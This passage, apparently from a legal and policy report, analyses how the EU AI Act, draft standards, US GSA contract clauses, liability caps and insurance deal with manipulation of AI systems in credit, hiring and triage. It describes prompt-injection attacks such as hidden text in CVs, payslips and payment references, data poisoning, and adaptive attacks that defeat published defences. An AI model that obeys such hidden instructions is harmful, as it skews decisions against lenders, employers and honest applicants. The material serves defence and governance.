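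The position could still change in two ways. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where it will limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, because a Section A law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). Parliament's public health committee largely kept the wider proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026.

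If the move becomes law, Article 15(5) will no longer apply directly to a mole-sorting system. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so it would not apply either. Protection against manipulated photographs would then depend on the AI provisions in the device rules.

### Whether an applicant is an "unauthorised third party"

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a loan applicant whom the lender invited to upload a payslip. This is so whether the applicant changes the salary on the payslip from €2,400 to €4,200 or leaves it alone and adds invisible instructions for how the lender's model should rate the application.

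On the narrow reading, neither applicant is an "unauthorised third party". Security lawyers normally call someone unauthorised when they have no permission to use a system, and both applicants had permission. Calling a person a third party to their own loan application is also odd. The GDPR supports this, because its definition of "third party" expressly excludes the person whose data an organisation is processing.

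On the broad reading, the test is permission to alter the output. The lender let the applicants submit evidence but not change how its model evaluates it. The applicants are also outside the dealings between the lender and the vendor, which owes the duty. The AI Act expressly adopts the GDPR's definitions of "personal data" and "profiling", but not its definition of "third party".

The broad reading is better, mainly because Article 15(5)'s list of attacks includes adversarial examples, which usually come from people who are allowed to submit inputs. If the duty did not cover attacks by those people, the vendor of a loan-scoring system would have to defend against crafted payslips only when they came from someone who was not allowed to submit them. Legislators who listed adversarial examples are unlikely to have meant to exclude the people most likely to use them.

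Recital 76 of the Act also helps, because it calls the attackers "malicious third parties" and doesn't mention permission. *prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft technical standard for Article 15(5), uses both phrases. Its definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection depend on whether the attacker tries to influence the system "contrary to its intended use", which describes the hidden text in the payslip well.

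Even on the broad reading, a lie counts as a cyberattack only if the third party also exploits a vulnerability in the system. The payslip with the altered salary is ordinary fraud, like a false degree on a CV. The payslip with invisible text worked only because of how the model processes language, so the vendor must defend against it.

Some people are hard to classify even on this reading. A recruiter who plants text in a friend's CV works for the deployer and is hardly a third party. A frightened patient who talks a triage chatbot into a reassuring answer is not malicious, though the patient may well be unauthorised in the broad sense. Article 15(4) may be the better basis for such cases, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people, regardless of who caused them or why.

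### What deployers owe

Article 26 separately requires the deployer to use the system according to the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

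Article 13 requires the vendor to state in the instructions the level of cybersecurity against which it tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A vendor of a CV screener built on a language model can hardly leave out prompt injection. If the instructions tell the employer to convert every CV to plain visible text, an employer that skips this step breaches Article 26 and gives the vendor a good defence.

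A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty is less useful against manipulation than it looks. An employer controls which file types it accepts, but not what applicants write in their CVs. Representativeness also concerns whether the data suits the purpose, not whether somebody has tampered with it.

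Human oversight will catch some attacks, but a recruiter who sees only a score and a short summary cannot see white text on a white page. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. In the lending example where customers repaid small loans to poison the next year's model, the lender could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs before the bad loans appeared, unless another law required it to keep them.

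Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), describes cybersecurity as the responsibility of both the vendor and the deployer in its guide to Article 15, which includes annexes on access policies and staff training for each. This stretches the law, because the Act assigns Article 15's requirements to vendors, but it makes sense as practical advice because only the deployer sees the CVs and payslips as they arrive.

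### How a harmonised standard creates a presumption

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. At the Commission's request, experts from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft a standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. It becomes a harmonised standard, with legal effect, only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a vendor follows it, the vendor's system is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex will match each requirement in the Act to clauses in the standard.

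A vendor doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it uses another method, it must show that the method is good enough. If it does follow the standard, the presumption shifts the practical burden to the authority, which can still challenge the system but has to explain what is wrong with it. The presumption doesn't protect a vendor whose system departs from the standard.

The presumption matters more because most vendors will assess their own systems. For credit, recruitment and benefits systems, the Act requires only an internal check by the vendor. The vendor will decide whether it has followed the standard, and an authority may look at the result only after something has gone wrong. For medical devices that need an independent assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements.

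The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from July, lists the standards on cybersecurity, risk management, logging and human oversight as under development.

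CEN and CENELEC have tried to catch up by shortening the procedure. Under a temporary measure described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that is well received at the public enquiry can skip the final vote. CEN and CENELEC then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves months, but if a commenter finds a flaw in a security standard, vendors could benefit from the presumption of conformity for some time before it is fixed.

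Public access to the standards is also in question. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent. Standards bodies usually charge for their texts, and the German body, DIN (2026), lists the cybersecurity draft from €149.80. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest can require the Commission to disclose them. A rejected applicant may need to rely on that judgment to find out what the vendor should have done.

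### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers security weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional ones, such as poorly protected servers, to other standards. Its scope follows Article 15(5) almost word for word. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, which the Article lacks.

A vendor following the draft would first describe the system, its setting and the assets that need protection. It would then identify vulnerabilities and threats, work out which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the results. The chapter on measures covers each attack in Article 15(5) in turn, and most of it follows the Act's sequence of preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, so the draft is written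 on the assumption, which the NCSC shares, that some attacks will succeed.

Its testing chapter covers adversarial testing, resistance to poisoning and red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. It also covers what testers should assume an attacker knows and which events should trigger new tests. Both matter for a CV screener, because an applicant who knows which language model the employer uses can practise on it at home, and a new version of the model may respond differently to text that had no effect on the old one.

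The draft gives about one page to threats to generative AI, including language models, without the five-part sequence, and about three pages to adversarial attacks on other models. That may not be enough for the kind of attack that applicants can most easily try. The draft's definition of data poisoning does cover documents that a system looks up while it is running, which would include a web page planted to damage a borrower's rating.

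prEN 18282 probably does not set a pass mark. Its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which is too short to give separate thresholds for credit models, CV screeners and medical image classifiers. Vendors will probably have to set their own criteria and justify them. The introduction also allows a vendor to use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided it explains this in its technical documentation. According to the introduction, the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. The draft therefore mainly sets out a process, though a demanding one if an authority reads the vendor's justifications closely.

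In Germany, DIN published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. The enquiry has closed, but in October European Parliament Research still counted every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as under development. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet that date, vendors would have less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties begin, and the Commission must still cite the standard before the presumption applies.

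### Other standards and guidance

While vendors wait for harmonised standards, they can use several other documents, though none creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The most formal is ETSI EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published in late 2025. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, national standards bodies approved it, so it is a full European Standard. It is not a harmonised standard, however, and a vendor that advertises compliance with a "European AI security standard" may mislead buyers who do not know the difference.

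*Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes a standard that closely follows a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025 and applies to operators as well as developers. It uses "shall" for mandatory provisions and "should" for recommendations. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators are expected to test it again before they deploy it. Both must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Woolslayer is enthusiastic about security testing, but he works for HackerOne, which sells it. The standard sets a process that an auditor can check, but a developer could carry out the tests and still have a system that fails many of them.

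ISO/IEC 27090 is an international document that defines terms and gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It sets no requirements, so a system cannot be assessed for compliance with it. The draft European standard prEN 18282 takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes, and still cited that document as a draft in May 2026.

AESIA's guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, is closer to a working manual. It works through assets, vulnerabilities and controls in turn, and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried to apply the AI Act before it took effect. One of its two worked examples is an automatic system for granting aid, so a benefits agency can see how the advice might apply to its own case. The guide has no legal force, and AESIA warns against treating its list of threats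 as complete.

The American documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, and discusses the limits of known defences. It provides a good vocabulary for contracts and test reports, since parties who use its terms will at least agree on which attack they are discussing.

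NIST's control overlays are meant to be more practical. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. An overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations, including the use of predictive AI, generative AI and AI agents. They would specify which safeguards an agency should use, but not what share of attacks those safeguards must stop. In this report's terms they are a process, and probably the easiest one for an agency to adopt because its staff already know the catalogue.

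### What a passed test can prove

None of these documents clearly sets a pass mark, and there is a technical reason for that. Suppose a vendor tries 300 injected CVs on its screener and none changes the score. If those CVs are a fair sample of what applicants will send, the vendor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues found roughly 2,000 injected CVs in live use, and a 1% success rate among that many would give about twenty applicants a score they had not earned.

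The larger problem is that attackers are adaptive, meaning that they see what fails and try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, designed attacks tailored to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests may have been honest, but they measured resistance to attacks that people had invented before seeing the defence.

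A system that hides its scores and limits resubmissions will be harder to beat than a laboratory result suggests, because an applicant who gets one rejection email a month has fewer chances to adapt than a researcher with unlimited attempts. This protection disappears if applicants can buy access to the same screening software, or if one of them finds a text that works and posts it online. The employer can then no longer rely on the vendor's 1% estimate for the next batch of CVs.

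A vendor can follow prEN 18282 carefully, benefit from the presumption of conformity and still have its system successfully attacked. The attack does not prove that the vendor broke Article 15(5), since the Act requires appropriate resilience and the draft standard disclaims any guarantee, but it does put the vendor on notice. Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life, and a vendor with reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

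An authority or court reviewing the attack will find the vendor's test records more useful than the mere fact of conformity. The records should show when the vendor last tested the system, what it assumed the attacker knew, and whether the testers could change their attacks after seeing the defence. A vendor that tested only against a fixed list of known phrases may have followed the procedure, but it will struggle to show that it prepared for an applicant who can write a new one.

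## What buyers demand in contracts and how contracts divide the loss

A buyer can ask a vendor for more than the law requires. An employer can write into the contract now that its CV screener must be tested by people who adapt their attacks, before the EU AI Act's security duty starts in December 2027. The contract also sets how much the vendor pays if an attack succeeds. Governments have more bargaining power than most buyers and publish their terms, which mostly protect the buyer's data and contain little about manipulated outputs.

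### What US federal agencies ask for

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-22, which governs how federal agencies buy AI. Their contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and should let the agency test and monitor the system after buying it. Each agency decides whether those tests include adversarial inputs. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, adds duties for uses of AI that it defines as high-impact.

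The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for those contracts, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). After industry objected, GSA issued a narrower draft in June that covered only large language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts in detail.

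GSA settled the wording in late September, but not yet as a formal regulation. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its existing purchasing rules. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and stays in force until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley describes the final text in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from October. The three versions differ on several points that matter for manipulation:

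| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, unless the LLM is incidental or part of a common commercial product | LLMs, and products in which an LLM is a material feature, if they handle government data |
| Companies further up the supply chain | Vendor answers for their compliance | Vendor must exercise due diligence, and either pass on the duties or obtain written confirmation of compliance | Vendor must use best efforts to vet subcontractors, and pass on duties to those that handle government data |
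| Notice of a breach of the clause | No separate duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches, within 72 hours |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### Whether the GSA clause covers a manipulated score

Suppose an agency buys a CV screener under the clause, and hidden text in one applicant's CV raises the score from 60 to 90. Neither draft of the clause required the vendor to test for this kind of manipulation. Will and the Wiley alert describe changes made in the final version, but none of those changes adds such a duty.

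The March draft came closest in its data protection terms, which required reasonable safeguards against "unauthorized alteration, or corruption" of government data and defined that data to include the system's outputs. If hidden text makes a score wrong from the start, it is open to dispute whether the text "alters" the score. The same dispute arises over data breaches under the GDPR.

The final clause requires reasonable efforts to design and configure the model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask it for facts or analysis. A buyer could also argue that a screener does not prioritise accuracy if it lets applicants choose their own scores. But this wording replaced a set of "unbiased AI principles" aimed mainly at political slant, and a vendor would say that the clause has nothing to do with security.

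The agency's right to run its own tests is probably more useful. The agency may assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to cover tests with hidden instructions. Under both drafts, the agency could also keep its test material secret, so a vendor could not tune its product to pass. The final clause lets the agency suspend use of the model at any time. An agency with a few skilled testers could therefore find the flaw and stop using the screener, but the clause does not require it to run tests.

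Both drafts required vendors to report security incidents, as defined in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, within 72 hours. The definition covers events that jeopardise the integrity of information or an information system "without lawful authority", and does not require a break-in. The hidden text probably qualifies, since an applicant has no authority to rewrite the marking instructions. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft did not define an AI-specific incident. The objection has merit, because a vendor's security team may not recognise a CV with hidden text as a reportable incident.

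Some of the data protection terms could make manipulation harder to investigate. The March draft allowed staff to look at government data when responding to an incident. The June draft instead called for audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log would show when the screener read a CV but not the white text in it. The NCSC's David C, by contrast, recommends potentially keeping the full input and output. An agency bound by such a term should keep the original files itself.

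Both drafts also barred vendors from using government data to improve their models. A vendor that found a new kind of hidden instruction in a CV submitted to a federal agency might therefore not be able to use that CV to train a detector for its other customers. The Coalition made a similar complaint about error reports and asked GSA to let vendors use feedback with the identifying details removed.

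The final clause requires vendors to tell the agency within seven days about material changes that weaken a model's safeguards or make its outputs less truthful. Vendors would have to report an update that makes the screener easier to manipulate, but not a new attack on an unchanged model, which is how many of these flaws are discovered.

In June, GSA asked whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign control of LLMs, where changes to the model could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*). An applicant can also covertly affect a decision, without controlling the supplier or changing the model.

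Limiting the clause to LLMs also left out other systems that people can manipulate. The March draft covered a model that sorts photographs or one that scores benefit claims from a list of numbers, but the final clause covers such models only if an LLM is a material part of the product.

### Industry's objections and GSA's response

Most vendors of AI tools do not build the language models those tools use. The Coalition said that large model suppliers offer standard terms, refuse to negotiate them, and do not sign statements of compliance for individual customers. Vendors would therefore owe the government duties that they could not pass on to those suppliers. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour that would protect a vendor from liability if a model supplier refused to cooperate.

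Other companies objected to how the rule treated open-weight models, which anyone can download. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the obligations on developers of these models unworkable. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Nvidia argued that obligations should be tied to the data, not to who developed the model.

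GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point. Under the final clause, a vendor must pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a vendor's CV screener sends each CV to a model supplier's servers, the clause covers that supplier. If the vendor instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles the data and probably has no duties under the clause, even if the model is unusually easy to manipulate.

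GSA told Will that it had revised the clause to clarify the vendor's obligations and improve "commercial workability". The vendor is still responsible for implementing the clause, and none of the reported changes amounts to the safe harbour that the Coalition wanted. Leaving the vendor responsible seems right for manipulation, because a vendor can test its own screener without the supplier's help, for example by putting hidden text in a few hundred CVs and checking the results. The vendor does have a fair complaint about vouching for the training data, since it cannot inspect how its supplier trained the model.

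The Coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model suppliers and publish a list of those that agree. This would be better than asking each small vendor to negotiate. GSA could also ask for terms the clause lacks, such as prompt notice when a supplier learns of a new attack.

### European, British and military buyers

The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI are better suited to the risk of manipulation. A public buyers' network supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version's clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity follows Article 15 of the AI Act. A public hospital that includes this clause can enforce it before the Act's own duty applies, and against a vendor whose older system may never have to meet that duty.

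The clauses are voluntary and designed to be attached to a main contract. They do not cover liability, acceptance or payment. The hospital could therefore prove that the vendor broke the cybersecurity clause and still recover very little, because the vendor's lawyers wrote a low liability cap into the main contract.

In the UK, the government's *AI Playbook* from February 2025 advises departments on buying AI and warns them about attacks such as prompt injection. It does not bind vendors. Many government contracts also require Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls such as firewalls and malware protection, but a certified company can still sell a CV screener that follows instructions inserted in a CV.

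The UK technology department's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which ETSI's standard closely follows, calls for systems designed to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. This is the provision that would cover manipulability. A department buying an AI system can make it binding by requiring compliance in the contract. The code does not limit how much manipulation is acceptable, so the department would be wise to state in the contract how much it will tolerate.

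American defence law is the most explicit about this problem. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Department of Defense to adopt an AI security policy that covers threats including "adversarial prompt injection". A separate section required it to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and put them into its purchasing rules. Neither section binds suppliers by itself, so a supplier's duty depends on the wording of its contract. The requirements focus on highly capable systems that foreign attackers might want to steal or tamper with, so a tool that sorts job applications for an army base may not be a priority.

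### Warranties, acceptance tests and notice of new attacks

Private buyers usually start from the vendor's standard contract. It may include a warranty, or contractual promise, that the software will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation says that a screening tool ranks candidates against the job criteria, an employer can rely on this warranty when the tool instead follows a candidate's instructions. But many vendors also state that AI outputs may be inaccurate and that the customer must check them, and they can cite this in response.

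No vendor can honestly warrant that its system will never be manipulated, so it is better for buyers to ask for promises about what the vendor will do. For example, the vendor could promise to convert every CV to visible text before the model reads it, to test each new model version with attackers who can adapt, and to give the buyer the test results. The buyer can check these promises against the vendor's records without arguing about whether the security was reasonable.

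An acceptance test lets the buyer look for the flaw before paying. An employer could take 200 old CVs, add hidden instructions to a copy of each, and run both sets through the screener. The contract would state how many copies may score more than, say, five points above the originals. The employer should write the instructions itself, keep them secret from the vendor, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

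An agency that skips this test may be unable to recover its losses from the vendor. Under the US government's standard terms for commercial products, a vendor is not liable for consequential damages caused by defects in items the agency has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses that follow indirectly from a breach, as opposed to the cost of the defective product itself. If a benefits agency accepts a tool that claimants can manipulate and then overpays them, the vendor will argue that the overpayments are consequential damages.

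A buyer also needs to hear about attacks that researchers discover later. The contract can require the vendor to notify the buyer within a few days of learning that a technique works on its product, even if nobody is known to have used it. If the vendor worries that a notice will spread the attack before it has a fix, it can withhold the details at first and tell the buyer what to do in the meantime, such as having a person read every CV that scores above 85.

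### Caps, misuse exclusions and indemnities

Most commercial software contracts cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They usually also exclude lost profits and consequential loss. Some set a higher cap for data breaches, but it will not normally apply to a manipulated score if no data is disclosed. A buyer that wants the higher cap to apply can define a security incident to include any input that changes the instructions the system follows.

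Vendors have good reason to cap their liability, because hidden text that manipulates a popular screening tool may affect every customer at once. A vendor with 300 customers cannot promise to cover all their losses for a fee of a few thousand dollars each. A cap also makes buyers more careful about how much they rely on the tool.

But a cap weakens the vendor's incentive to fix the product. Suppose a vendor has one large customer, its liability is capped at $200,000, and a better defence would cost $300,000. The vendor would lose money by building the defence, even if the customer stands to lose millions without it. The customer could offer to pay for the work, but only if it knows about the flaw.

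Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions that vary by place. Many American states will not let a company limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In England and Wales, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a cap in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable.

St Albans council benefited from that rule after buying software from ICL to help set a local tax. An error overstated the population, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000. In 1994 the High Court refused to enforce the cap, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed in 1996 but reduced the damages. A council that buys a benefits tool on a vendor's standard terms could make a similar argument. A business that negotiated its terms with a vendor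 of similar size will find that argument harder to make, because the Court of Appeal upheld a cap in those circumstances in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* in 2001.

Exclusions can prevent the employer from recovering even the capped amount. A vendor may exclude losses caused by "misuse" of the product, then argue that an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is misusing it. If the exclusion covers only misuse by the customer and its users, the employer should win this argument, because the applicant is neither. An exclusion for misuse by "any third party" is much riskier for the employer, because it covers nearly everyone who would want to manipulate the screener.

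Terms about customer content are easier to overlook. Many contracts make the customer responsible for all material it puts into the service. If an applicant hides text in a CV and the employer's system uploads it, the contract may treat that text as the employer's own content. A vendor could use such a term to avoid responsibility for the material its product is supposed to read. Buyers should ask for an exception for material from applicants, patients or claimants.

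AI vendors' indemnities give buyers limited protection because they mostly cover claims by outsiders, especially claims that the product infringes someone's copyright. If a rejected candidate sues an employer, an indemnity might cover the claim if the parties drafted it broadly enough. But a lender that approves bad loans suffers the loss itself, so it has no outside claim to pass on to the vendor. Some model suppliers' terms also require the vendor to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the vendor's use of the model.

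### Who pays for a loss of $2 million

The figures in this example are invented. A lender uses an LLM tool to assess small-business loan applications and follows its recommendations. A group of borrowers hides instructions in their supporting letters. The lender approves 100 loans that it would otherwise have refused and loses $20,000 on each, or $2 million in total.

The borrowers have disappeared with the money. The lender pays the vendor $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. The vendor buys access to a language model for $40,000 a year on the supplier's standard terms, which cap the supplier's liability at $40,000 and contain no promise about resisting prompt injection.

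| Outcome | Lender bears | Vendor bears | Model supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor broke the contract; supplier did not | $1,800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Both vendor and supplier broke their contracts | $1,800,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Vendor kept its promises, or a misuse exclusion applies | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor broke the contract, which has a $1 million cap for manipulated outputs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
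| Vendor broke the contract, and a court refuses to enforce the cap | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The first outcome is probably the best the lender can expect under an ordinary contract, and it leaves the lender with 90% of the loss. Holding the supplier liable as well makes no difference to the lender, which has no contract with the supplier, so the extra $40,000 goes to the vendor.

In the last outcome, the lender recovers everything only if the vendor can pay. A small software company with $500,000 in the bank could become insolvent, leaving the lender with at least $1.5 million of the loss. A lender that negotiates a higher cap should also ask the vendor to carry enough insurance to cover it.

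A federal agency in the lender's position would recover little under the GSA clause. On a $200,000 order, the vendor would owe at most $50,000 towards the cost of removing the system, and only after a termination for cause. This cap does not apply to other claims for breach of contract, but those would be subject to the standard terms on consequential damages.

In the example, the buyer bears the loss. If the tool had rejected 100 good businesses because of web pages a competitor had planted, those businesses would bear most of the loss. They are not parties to any of these contracts, and the cap does not normally limit what they can claim from the vendor in tort.

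### Whether insurance pays when nobody broke in

Insurance might cover the losses that the contract leaves with the buyer, but many policies have the same problem as security law because they are worded for break-ins. A cyber policy typically pays after a "security failure" or "unauthorised access" to the insured company's systems. The borrowers in the example used the ordinary application page, so the lender's recovery depends on whether the policy's wording covers unauthorised instructions as well as unauthorised entry.

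Universal American, a health insurer, lost more than $18 million when healthcare providers entered claims in its computer system for services they had never supplied. Its own insurance policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of electronic data. In 2015 New York's highest court held that this phrase covered hacking and similar unauthorised access, but not false information from people who were allowed to use the system.

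Three years later a federal appeals court, applying New York law, reached a different result for Medidata, a software company. Thieves had sent its staff emails with code that made the sender look like a senior executive, and the company paid out about $4.8 million. The court held that the policy covered the loss because the thieves had manipulated the email system, even though they had not hacked into it in the usual way.

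The two cases suggest that such a policy would not cover a loss from a false income figure, because a borrower who lies is like the dishonest healthcare providers. A loss from hidden text that takes over the model has a reasonable chance of being covered, since a borrower who writes instructions for the model is closer to the thieves who made the email system display the wrong sender. But both cases depended on particular policy wording, so a lender would do better to have its insurer name prompt injection in the policy than to rely on this comparison.

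The crime insurance that banks buy against fraud also usually excludes losses from borrowers who do not repay, with narrow exceptions, such as for dishonest employees and certain forged documents. An insurer could therefore treat the $2 million as ordinary bad debt.

Professional liability insurance, which technology companies often buy as "errors and omissions" cover, suits the vendor better. It pays when a customer claims that the vendor's work was faulty, and does not usually require a break-in. In the example, it could pay the vendor's $200,000, less any excess. It does not pay the lender for the lender's own bad loans. It also commonly excludes liability that exists only because the vendor promised more than the law required. If a vendor guarantees total protection against prompt injection, its insurance may therefore not cover claims based on that guarantee.

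General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to physical property. It will not normally pay for a lost job or a bad loan. It might apply if a patient is harmed because someone manipulated a triage tool, although many policies exclude professional and medical services.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, and the others are narrower. An insurer that adopts the broad version could refuse to pay for harm from a manipulated triage chatbot. A model that only produces a risk score from a list of numbers is less clearly "generative", so the hospital's cover may depend on a technical detail it never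 considered.

These exclusions make little difference to the lender, which had no general liability cover for bad loans anyway. Exclusions in professional liability policies would matter far more, because those policies are the vendor's most likely source of money to pay a claim. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that removes cover for nearly any use of AI. If the vendor's policy contains such an exclusion, the lender may recover only what the vendor can pay from its own funds, even if the contract caps liability at $1 million.

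Insurers, like vendors, worry that a single manipulative text could produce claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. Some now sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI models that perform worse than an agreed standard. A buyer should check whether such a policy counts deliberate manipulation as poor performance. The insurer may also ask for the adversarial test results that the buyer should have requested from the vendor.

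## Credit decisions

Banks automated credit scoring decades before language models existed. Bank regulators have long experience with models that fail because someone built them badly or kept using them too long, but less with sound models that fail because someone manipulated their inputs.

### What a lender reads and who controls it

Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* describes a lending process in which AI reads the payslips, identity documents and bank statements that applicants upload. In such a process, one model can extract figures, such as a monthly salary, and a second can use them to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. An applicant can try to manipulate either model. Hidden text in a payslip may change what the first extracts if it is a language model, and a carefully chosen income figure may skew the second's estimate.

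A lender can fetch transactions directly from the applicant's bank, with the applicant's permission, instead of relying on uploaded statements. The applicant cannot edit these records, but many payments carry a short reference written by the sender. Anyone who knows the account number could therefore send a small payment to add text to the input of a language model that sorts the transactions. The sender could be a friend who wants the applicant approved or, just as easily, someone who wants the applicant refused.

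Business plans and letters explaining missed payments leave more room for hidden instructions. Identity checks, which usually compare a photo of a document with a selfie or short video, are instead vulnerable to altered or AI-generated faces. If an applicant passes with one, the lender may accurately score a file that belongs to someone else.

Credit bureau records are the hardest to manipulate because other lenders supply most of the entries. But a lender that adds results from its own web searches to the bureau's file lets in material from anyone who can publish a web page.

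### How well attacks on credit models work

A model that scores a fixed list of numbers cannot follow instructions, so a manipulator has to find numbers that move the applicant past the lender's cut-off. In an invented example, a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and its model puts one applicant at 11%. If each extra €100 of stated monthly income multiplies the estimated odds of default by 0.96, overstating monthly income by €300 lowers the estimated risk to about 9.9%, and the applicant gets the loan despite being no more likely to repay it.

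Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested such attacks on data from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. They attacked logistic regression (the traditional method) and two kinds of neural network. The attacks could change only the features that an applicant controls.

The researchers used four attacks. Two calculate which changes will most increase the model's error, one in a single step and the other in many small steps. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth corrupts values at random. They then retrained the models on manipulated examples, a defence called adversarial training, and tested every version against every attack.

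Retraining on one attack gave strong protection against that attack and good protection against similar ones, but much less against random corruption. Training on a mixture gave the most balanced protection without making the models worse on honest applications. A lender that tests its model only against the attack it trained on will overestimate the model's security. The calculated attacks may overstate the risk from ordinary applicants, because these attacks need access to the inside of the model.

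An earlier study, *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), tested attacks on a real bank's system for approving overdrafts. Standard attacks failed because they produced applications whose figures contradicted each other. The researchers then wrote a search method that kept the figures consistent, and it generated thousands of valid applications that fooled the model. Adversarial training made that attack fail, but given the later results, the bank should not assume that the training would stop a different attack.

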